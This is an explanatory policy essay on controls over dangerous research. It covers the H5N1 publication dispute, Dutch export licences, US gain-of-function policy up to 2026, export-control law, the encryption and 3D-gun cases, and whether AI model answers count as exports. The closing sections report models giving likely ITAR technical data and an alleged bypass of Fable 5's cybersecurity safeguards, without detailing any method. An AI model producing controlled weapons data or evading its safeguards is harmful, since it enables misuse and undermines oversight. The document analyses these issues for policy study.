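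The board's options had changed by the second vote. In November members could recommend redaction, but in March they understood that a paper would be published either in full or not at all. Keim and several colleagues said they would still have preferred controlled access. The second vote therefore shows that twelve members preferred publication to suppression, but not whether they thought redaction was a mistake or what they would have done if the access system had been ready.

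On 19 April the government accepted the board's advice. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, wrote that the information had clear value in preparing for a pandemic. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

That November the board set out four features that might justify restricting a paper on H5N1:

1. The research produces a virus that spreads more easily or causes worse disease, and that could do substantial harm.
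2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Vaccines, drugs or other defences are missing, scarce or unreliable.
4. Someone could misuse the results with little extra information, and with skills and equipment that are easy to get.

The board did not require a paper to have all four features. A large enough danger under the first could outweigh doubts about the others. The board also suggested that a delay until defences were ready might be appropriate. But it acknowledged that such assessments were "informed but subjective judgments", and its own members had disagreed about the first and fourth features after reading the same manuscript.

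### A licence to send a manuscript

Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government. The American dispute had surprised Dutch officials, and according to slides posted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, an export licence seemed to be the only tool they had. In a letter to parliament on 7 March 2012, the health minister, Edith Schippers, said that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed a permit. *Science* is an American journal, so submitting a manuscript counted as an export. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that the government would weigh the health and safety risks before granting a permit. No European government had required such a permit for a scientific paper before.

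Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. In mid-April he said he would send the revised paper without one, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported. He then applied under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that he might otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. The government granted the licence before the end of April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

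Fouchier's employer challenged the permit requirement in court as a matter of principle. In September 2013 judges in Haarlem sided with the government, ruling that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013). Fouchier said he was "stunned". CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need a permit too.

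In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the government could require a licence. The judges said that since Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, there was nothing left to dispute, and the lower court should never have taken the case. By complying, he had in effect lost the chance of a ruling on whether Dutch virologists needed a licence, and a cautious virologist would presumably still apply for one.

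The licence had much more force than the American board's advice, because the Dutch government could have blocked publication by refusing it. But the licence review too came after the experiments were over and many specialists had seen the results.

### Why the journal stage was too late

Relman said that nobody wanted to settle such questions "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute", and people on both sides of the vote agreed.

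By then the viruses existed, and withholding a paper could not stop them escaping from a laboratory. Colleagues, reviewers and conference audiences had also heard about the work. The researchers had spent years on it in good faith, with government money, and needed publications for their careers. Tom Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre, argued that deciding at the start of the research would be fairer to the scientists, their institutions and the journals.

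Another reason is that a government funds a risky virus experiment so that health officials and other scientists can learn from the result. If it keeps the result secret, people still bear the risk of an accident but lose much of the benefit. The decision about sharing should therefore be made together with the decision about whether to do the experiment.

The board had recommended early review in 2007. According to *Scientific American*, the advice was largely ignored because scientists resisted the extra procedures. Such a review would probably have flagged the H5N1 projects, since they changed which animals the virus could infect and how easily it spread, and both changes were on Fink's list.

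The weakness of early review is that nobody knows what an experiment will show, a problem the NSA had already met with Rivest's grant. Flu researchers objected to rules about results that they could "reasonably anticipate", arguing that they would not need to do the experiment if they knew how it would turn out. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, replied that any rule meant to prevent a risky experiment has to rely on a forecast.

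### From papers to grants

On 29 March 2012, while the board was still meeting, the government released a policy on the dual-use research it funded. Agencies had to look for projects that combined any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins with any of seven kinds of result. If they could not reduce the risks enough, they could refuse funding. The policy would have covered the H5N1 experiments, though it held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as much less dangerous work. Keim also complained that it did not require review by people without a stake in the outcome.

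In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, added a stricter framework for H5N1 research alone. Each project had to meet seven conditions and get approval from officials above the funding agency. One condition was that the new virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because research on a virus that would never appear in nature creates a danger without helping anyone prepare for a natural threat. Another was that the researchers expected to share their results widely.

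The next change came from accidents unrelated to publication. In 2014 American government laboratories reported shipping live anthrax by mistake, finding forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminating a mild flu culture with H5N1. That October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. One group of scientists had called for such work to stop until someone had measured its risks. A rival group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, said the research was safe and essential, and its benefits were hard to predict.

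The pause lasted three years. In 2016 the NSABB proposed basing extra review on what a project might produce rather than on the organism it started with. Even a project that began with a harmless organism would need review if researchers could reasonably expect it to create a pathogen likely to spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. The White House adopted most of this in January 2017. It also replaced the earlier condition that results be "broadly shared" with one that they be "responsibly communicated", which left room to withhold some of them from publication.

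HHS put the rules into practice in December 2017 and resumed funding. Over the next seven years it reviewed four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another, and turned down the last. Epstein reports that the low number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In 63 of 361 responses to one survey, biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the reviewers missed most of the work.

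The term "gain-of-function" also caused confusion in the dispute over research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded such research there, and Anthony Fauci insisted that it had not. Both could be right by their own definitions, because Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that the 2017 rules required HHS to review.

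In May 2024 the government published a broader policy, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, said it vastly expanded the range of research needing review and placed substantial new burdens on institutions. Epstein thought the policy also had a gap, because it dropped the condition about pathogens that could plausibly cause a pandemic on their own.

### The ban of 2026

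The 2024 policy barely had time to operate. It took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order against dangerous gain-of-function research. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* said that the order replaced NIH's arrangements for the policy and that NIH would accept no new applications for such work. In June, NIH said that it would end funding for these projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, as the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* explains, but the government took more than 14 months.

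The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition covers work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible and changing which hosts it can infect, so the H5N1 experiments would very probably not qualify for federal funding today.

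Research that might meet the definition can still go ahead if a new review body finds that it does not. Earlier reviewers asked whether the benefits of creating a dangerous virus justified the risks. The new body's main task is to make sure that researchers do not create one. But under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm, so they may end up having much the same argument when they decide whether research meets the definition.

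Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition, and the review body may check up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If a project unexpectedly produces a prohibited result, the researchers must stop and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

Journals are only advised that they "should consider" setting up their own reviews and that editors "could consider" looking at some manuscripts more strictly than usual. Authors have to describe their precautions if a journal asks. In 2011 the government made publication the main point of control, but it now applies nearly all its pressure through funding.

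The ban covers only federally funded research. Institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research in the country. A private laboratory could therefore do an experiment that a university could not and submit the results to a journal, in which case review before publication might be the only review the work receives.

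In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion.

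Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to tell institutions how to comply. Later that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described NIH-flagged research as paused until the agency set its own requirements. The rules at the funding stage are now the strictest ever, but many scientists cannot yet tell exactly what they allow.

### An access system that was ready in time

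Controlled access to a paper's details eventually became practical, at least on a small scale. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, from Microsoft and other organisations, on the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. The article is public, but the authors gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

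IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with the material. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they may use and share what they receive. The arrangement also allows for releasing material once it is no longer sensitive, and for passing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work.

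This meets the condition that the editors set in 2011. The system was in place before publication, and an independent body runs it, so the US government does not have to decide which foreign scientists to trust. But the audience is also much easier to serve, because the people who most need this data are the small number who build or test screening software. The H5N1 papers mattered to health ministries and flu laboratories worldwide, some of which would have objected to asking any outside organisation for permission.

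### Restrict the answers or the learning?

AI companies can also act early, by limiting what a model learns from its training data, or late, by restricting what the finished model says. Restricting answers is like redacting a manuscript, because the dangerous knowledge already exists and someone has to keep it from spreading.

By the time the NSABB acted, many flu researchers had already seen the two papers. A restriction on an AI model does not come quite as late. If nobody has yet asked the model a particular question, nobody has its answer, and a company that runs the model itself can still block that answer. With an open-weight model, the company loses that option on the day of release, so decisions about training matter more.

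To act early, a developer has to predict which material would make a model dangerous, which is the same kind of forecast that reviewing a grant requires. A virologist can at least begin with a list of pathogens and outcomes. The developer's forecast is harder because a model may combine thousands of harmless papers into something that none of them contains.

The 2026 policy mostly leaves this choice to developers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help malicious people synthesise pathogens, but chose to monitor the technology rather than ban funding for biology that uses it. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of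 concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the organism, so a scientist with a federal grant may use an AI model to design a virus that the policy would forbid them to create.

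## How did export controls come to cover technical knowledge?

Fouchier needed a Dutch licence to send his manuscript abroad under export controls, which governments first wrote for goods. In the United States, these controls began with the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let the president restrict business with enemy countries. The Export Control Act of 1949 gave the government similar power in peacetime, over technical data as well as products. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the 1949 act also let officials decide what to control largely without public comment or court review.

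Export controls cover technical data because a country that cannot buy a radar set may be able to build one if somebody sends it the drawings. The same reasoning can apply to a lecture, a thesis or a conversation in a laboratory, and in 1977 it led to a warning letter about a conference on codes.

### Two sets of rules

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses).

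Under ITAR, technical data is information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, including blueprints, photographs and instructions. The definition, in *§ 120.33 Technical data* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, also covers software directly related to defence articles and anything under an invention secrecy order, like the one Davida received. It excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, basic descriptions of what a system does, and information in the public domain. The EAR use "technology" to mean much the same thing, information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. So a lecturer can explain to anyone how infrared detectors work, but may need a licence to share the temperature and timing of each step in making a particular one.

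### One document, three recipients

Suppose an engineer in Ohio has written unpublished instructions for making an infrared sensor. ITAR applies to the instructions if the sensor is on the Munitions List, and the EAR apply if it is on the Commerce Control List.

She first emails the document to a Canadian colleague in Toronto. This is an export under both sets of rules because the document leaves the country. Commerce often requires no licence for Canada, so she may be free to send it under the EAR. ITAR also has an exemption for Canada, but it is narrower and depends on the data and who receives it.

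She then gives the document to a foreign graduate student in her laboratory. Nothing crosses a border, but this is a deemed export, and the rules differ on which country it counts as going to. Suppose the student was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts only the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which is Canada. The ITAR definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.50 Export*, counts every country where the student has ever held citizenship, so the engineer would also be exporting to Iran, for which the State Department normally refuses licences. If the student becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the deemed export rules stop applying.

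Finally, she posts the document on a public website. This makes it "published" under the EAR and therefore outside the controls. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* expressly includes posting on the internet. Her employer could still sue her for revealing its secrets, and the University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* notes that someone under a confidentiality agreement may not use this route.

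ITAR treats the posting differently. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain* lists newsstands, bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States, but not websites. Public release in any other form qualifies only if the responsible government agency has approved it first. If the engineer posts the document without that approval, the posting counts as an export to every country with internet access.

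The EAR can therefore require a licence for showing a document to one student but not for publishing it for anyone to read. This makes more sense as a way to protect information that companies already want to keep secret than as a way to limit the damage from each disclosure. Few firms would publish a valuable manufacturing process just to avoid applying for a licence.

### Why published research is exempt

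Requiring a licence to share information that anyone can look up would burden applicants without keeping the information secret. The US government faced this problem in 1979 under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. A court ordered *The Progressive* magazine not to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. The order ended after a newspaper published similar information.

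Americans also have a broad constitutional right to publish, so requiring permission for every technical article would be a prior restraint on a very large scale.

An exclusion limited to published information would not help scientists much, since they discuss their results with foreign colleagues and students long before publication. A second exclusion therefore covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The EAR also exempt manuscripts that authors send to editors and reviewers for publication, at home or abroad, so Fouchier would probably not have needed an American licence to submit his paper.

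The exclusion covers what comes out of the research, but not controlled information that a company lends to a laboratory for the research. Researchers can also lose the exclusion by agreeing to restrictions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a paper for its own trade secrets or briefly delays it to protect a patent. But a result of a kind the EAR control becomes subject to them if the researchers or their university decide to keep it restricted.

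Export law does not restrict a scientist who publishes a dangerous method, but if she withholds it because it is dangerous, she may need a licence to discuss it with a foreign student. The NSABB's plan for the H5N1 papers ran into the same problem. If researchers voluntarily send a paper to the US government for review, however, their work still counts as intended for publication, provided they release it in line with the outcome.

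### From the Corson report to a presidential directive

In the early 1980s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons, and some wanted to apply export controls to scientific communication. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Wallerstein wrote his account of the cryptography dispute for this panel.

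The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But very little of it had come from universities or open publication. The report's panel examined the cases of serious loss closely and found no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The Soviet Union had gained more by buying equipment legally, spying, trading illegally and getting goods through other countries.

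The panel thought even a useful paper might not help a Soviet weapons designer very soon. Soviet designers were conservative, and Soviet secrecy kept them apart from the scientists most likely to understand American research. The panel admitted that the lack of documented losses did not mean the Soviets were uninterested, and that Soviet intelligence services had greatly expanded their efforts to collect scientific information.

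The panel worried more about know-how, especially the "recipe" that turns a scientific principle into a product. The National Academies explained that people rarely pass this on well in writing or in a short conversation, and that a visitor learns it by working for a long time beside people who already have it. Because this knowledge is tacit, the government has a better reason to ask who joins a sensitive project than to stop anyone from publishing a paper. This also makes the deemed export rule easier to defend, at least for long research visits, though the rule applies equally to handing a visitor a single document.

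Against the possible benefits of secrecy the panel set its costs. Companies had shared information about the transistor freely in the early 1950s, and the panel credited this openness with helping the United States to dominate electronics and computing. It preferred what it called "security by accomplishment", staying ahead by doing better research, to security by secrecy. It recommended no restrictions at all on university research unless the technology met all four of these tests:

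- It is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For the few projects that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would have allowed written agreements. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from taking part, or ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel did not want officials to use ITAR or the EAR for this purpose. It also complained about the list of militarily critical technologies meant to guide officials. The list ran to about 700 pages,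 and part of it was classified, so some people who had to obey the controls could not read that part.

President Reagan went further in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), stated that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded university research, agencies were to use classification, and they had to consider this before awarding a grant. The directive did not include the panel's middle category. This may help explain why in 2011 NIH could only ask for cuts to two unclassified papers on research it had already funded.

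The directive's guarantee was always incomplete. It is a policy statement that a later president can change, though the Bush administration reaffirmed it in 2001. It applies to federally funded research and allows restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control laws. According to *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole that could let the administration reassert control.

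### Is computer code speech?

Encryption had stricter rules than other software. In the mid-1990s most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the Munitions List. In December 1996 President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, but the department did not apply its usual exclusion for published software to encryption. Putting encryption source code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it, although the same code printed in a book needed no licence.

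As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in a mathematical paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He later added instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish the paper, code and instructions, it told him that Snuffle was a munition under the older rules and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued, and continued the case against Commerce after the transfer.

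In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression that the First Amendment protects, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, because they could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court. Fifteen years earlier, Pierce had objected to the lack of court review under ITAR.

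This ruling is no longer good law, though people still cite it as having established that code is speech. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision. A district judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to use the remaining rules against Bernstein's research.

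Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. He also worried that the rules might stop him from accepting foreign students into his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*.

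A district judge ruled against Junger on the ground that source code is mostly functional rather than expressive. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The fact that code also runs on a machine matters at the next stage, when a court decides how far the government may regulate it.

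The Sixth Circuit said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government has to show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. The evidence did not settle this, and the rules had just changed, so the judges sent the case back without holding the encryption controls unconstitutional. The ruling therefore supports the argument that code is speech, but it does not establish how serious a danger would justify a licence.

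### Why the government relaxed the encryption rules

The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies sell mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post source code openly if they sent the government a copy or its web address. Encryption stayed on the control list and still formally required a licence, but the exceptions covered most ordinary commercial and academic use.

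Foreign availability was one of the main arguments for the change. Congress had first recommended in 1969 that officials consider whether buyers could get a controlled item elsewhere. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. If the US government blocked an American firm's sale, the customer could often buy something similar from a German or Israeli firm.

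American companies also complained about the cost. Many sold a strong version of their software at home and a weak one abroad, which foreign customers had little reason to want. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1997 a graduate student used a network of university computers to break a message with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year a purpose-built machine broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. Online shops and banks needed stronger encryption, and more than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

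The government's case for controls rested on delaying the spread of strong encryption. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that wider use of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets, including armies, terrorists and drug smugglers, to hide their communications. Controls could be useful without keeping strong encryption from every target. Most people use whatever comes with their computer or telephone, and many companies preferred to sell one weak version everywhere rather than maintain two. As long as that lasted, American intelligence agencies could read messages that strong encryption would have hidden.

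The government also planned to use the time gained through export controls to promote encryption that investigators could unlock. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators recover the key with legal authority. Two years later it offered easier export approval for software with keys of up to 64 bits, if a third party held a spare key. Almost everyone who commented on the Clipper standard opposed it, according to the National Research Council, and the wider effort failed.

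The controls probably delayed strong encryption, since millions of people used deliberately weakened software for years. It is hard to know how much intelligence this produced, because the evidence is secret. If Inman was right that early demand was weak, the controls caused only part of the delay. They also caused later security problems. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak export settings of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick them into using those settings, which left Americans as exposed as everyone else.

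### Files for printing guns

The encryption cases concerned code that programmers read as well as run. Files for a 3D printer are harder to classify, because many people who download them only want the object. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company led by Cody Wilson, posted files for a gun called the Liberator. *Printing Violence*, a report by the gun control group Everytown, calls it the first gun fully 3D-printed from plastic. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told Wilson to take them down while it decided whether they were technical data under ITAR. He complied, but copies were already circulating.

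Defense Distributed sued in 2015. In an early ruling, a Texas district judge treated the files as speech but refused to let the company post them, because he thought the government would probably win. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, also refused. It reasoned that the company could still publish later if it won, but nobody could recall the files if it posted them now and then lost. The majority left the free speech question open, and one judge dissented, calling the government's action a prior restraint.

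The case never reached a final ruling on that question. In 2018 the State Department settled, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay almost $40,000 towards its legal costs. A group of states sued in Seattle, and a judge blocked the change because the department had not followed proper procedures.

The government tried again by rewriting the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) accompanied a State Department rule that moved many firearms from ITAR to the EAR. The EAR ordinarily excludes published information, so anyone could then have freed the gun files from control by posting them. Commerce wrote an exception to prevent this. The states won another injunction, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions to take items off the Munitions List.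 According to the Federal Register (2021), the ruling took effect on 26 May, and the whole State Department rule took effect with it.

The courts decided these export cases on timing, procedure and their own power to review the decision, and no appeal court ruled in them on whether a file for printing a gun is protected speech. Commerce's fairly narrow exception covers files posted on the internet that are ready to go into a printer or machine tool to make a gun, or its frame or receiver. A written explanation of how to make the same gun falls outside the EAR once published, even if a skilled machinist could follow it.

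## Do export controls reach what an AI model says?

Unlike the gun files, which existed before anyone downloaded them, an AI model's answer can contain instructions that nobody has written before, produced for one person who asks. The export rules do not mention this case. The Law Reform Institute, a group that has studied how the rules apply to AI, argues in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that the rules cover such answers anyway. In June 2026 the US government went further and required a licence for any foreigner to use two models.

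### An answer as an export

ITAR and the EAR both define controlled information by its use, such as designing or producing a weapon. Neither definition depends on who wrote the information, so the institute sees no reason to exempt AI output. A missile guidance schematic would help a foreign army just as much if it came from a chatbot as from a leaked document.

An export also requires an exporter, because penalties fall on whoever is responsible for the export. A user in China who asks an American model for the schematic is the recipient, so the institute identifies the company that built and runs the model as the exporter. The EAR define the exporter as the person with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items out of the country, and the company decides who can use the model and which answers to block. In civil cases the government does not have to prove fault, so a company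 would not automatically escape liability because a user tricked its model. The institute does not cover open-weight models, since people run those on their own computers.

The institute accepts that many answers will fall outside the controls, because models learn largely from public text and the controls exclude public information. It gives three reasons why other answers will not be excluded. A model can combine scattered facts, or extrapolate from them, to produce instructions that no source contains. Some of its sources may be public under the EAR but not under ITAR, whose definition of public information does not list websites. And an answer to one user is not available to the public merely because the public can use the model.

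A model's private answer is not a publication, but this matters only when the information is new. A fact from a public web page stays outside the EAR even if a model gives it to one person in private. When the information is new, the EAR could penalise an AI company for telling one person something it was free to publish to everyone. This inconsistency does little harm with factory methods, which firms keep secret anyway, but an AI company usually has no interest in keeping its answers to users secret.

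### A test of models from four developers

The institute tested whether models already produce controlled information, working with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under ITAR. They asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of defence articles, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model gave information in at least one category that would likely count as ITAR technical data.

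The test showed that this can happen, but not how often. Nobody built anything from the answers, so some may have been wrong, and it is unclear whether a wrong design even counts as information needed to make a weapon. The institute sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules, but this means outsiders can't check the expert's judgement. However, a determined user who tried to defeat the safeguards would probably have got more information.

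If the institute is right, AI companies have a problem they cannot solve alone. An expert can need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the answer depends on who receives it. The same text might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be off limits to a Russian in Russia. A model has to answer in seconds, and users can lie about who and where they are. A company could avoid violations by blocking every subject on the control lists, but the lists cover so much of aerospace, manufacturing and computing that engineers and students would find the model nearly useless.

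The institute proposes strict requirements for the most sensitive technologies, looser ones for ordinary dual-use items, and more attention to what foreign models can already do. It does not want regulators to demand perfect compliance. The existing procedure for assessing foreign availability would be hard to apply to AI models, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers one item at a time and a single foreign model may be able to generate information about many.

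### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, just after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

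Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for something, effective immediately. The government had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A "foreign person" includes anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing both models, also lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

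The dispute was about the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with cybersecurity. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials believed someone had found a way around these safeguards, but that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to such techniques, and that recalling a model over one narrow technique would stop new releases across the industry. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

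The government's reasons emerged mostly outside the letter. According to the law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve this kind of letter. The government had not published its evidence when it issued the order, so outsiders could not tell how serious the bypass was.

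Some people suspected another motive for the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company describes its product as a munition "in every press release", a government will eventually believe it.

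On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government. It had been building Fable 5 into its products, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Three days later Commerce eased the restriction on Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, described a letter that let named organisations and their foreign employees use the model, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees.

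On 30 June, Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions after a review of security concerns, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted a letter saying that a licence was "no longer required" for Anthropic to export either model or give it to foreigners in the United States. S&P Global later called the outcome a partial reversal, which fits the earlier letter better than this one.

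Commerce kept the power to send another such letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow a voluntary procedure the president had ordered in June. Under that procedure, developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Pierce had similarly described the cryptographers' review as a voluntary scheme with a legal threat behind it.

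### Using a model and receiving one

Rozenshtein separates three things that an export control on AI might cover.

| | What the user gets | What a control would block |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Text, code or files | Particular technical information |
| Access | Use of a model on the company's computers | Every answer, dangerous or harmless |
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The model itself, to run and alter | Use of the model outside the company's control |

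The June letter in effect covered access, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chat with a model counts. The user gets replies but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

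The model also stays on Anthropic's computers when someone uses it from abroad. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use of controlled technology under export law. The bill suggests that current law does not cover remote access, which would weaken the government's case, but it does not prove this, because legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

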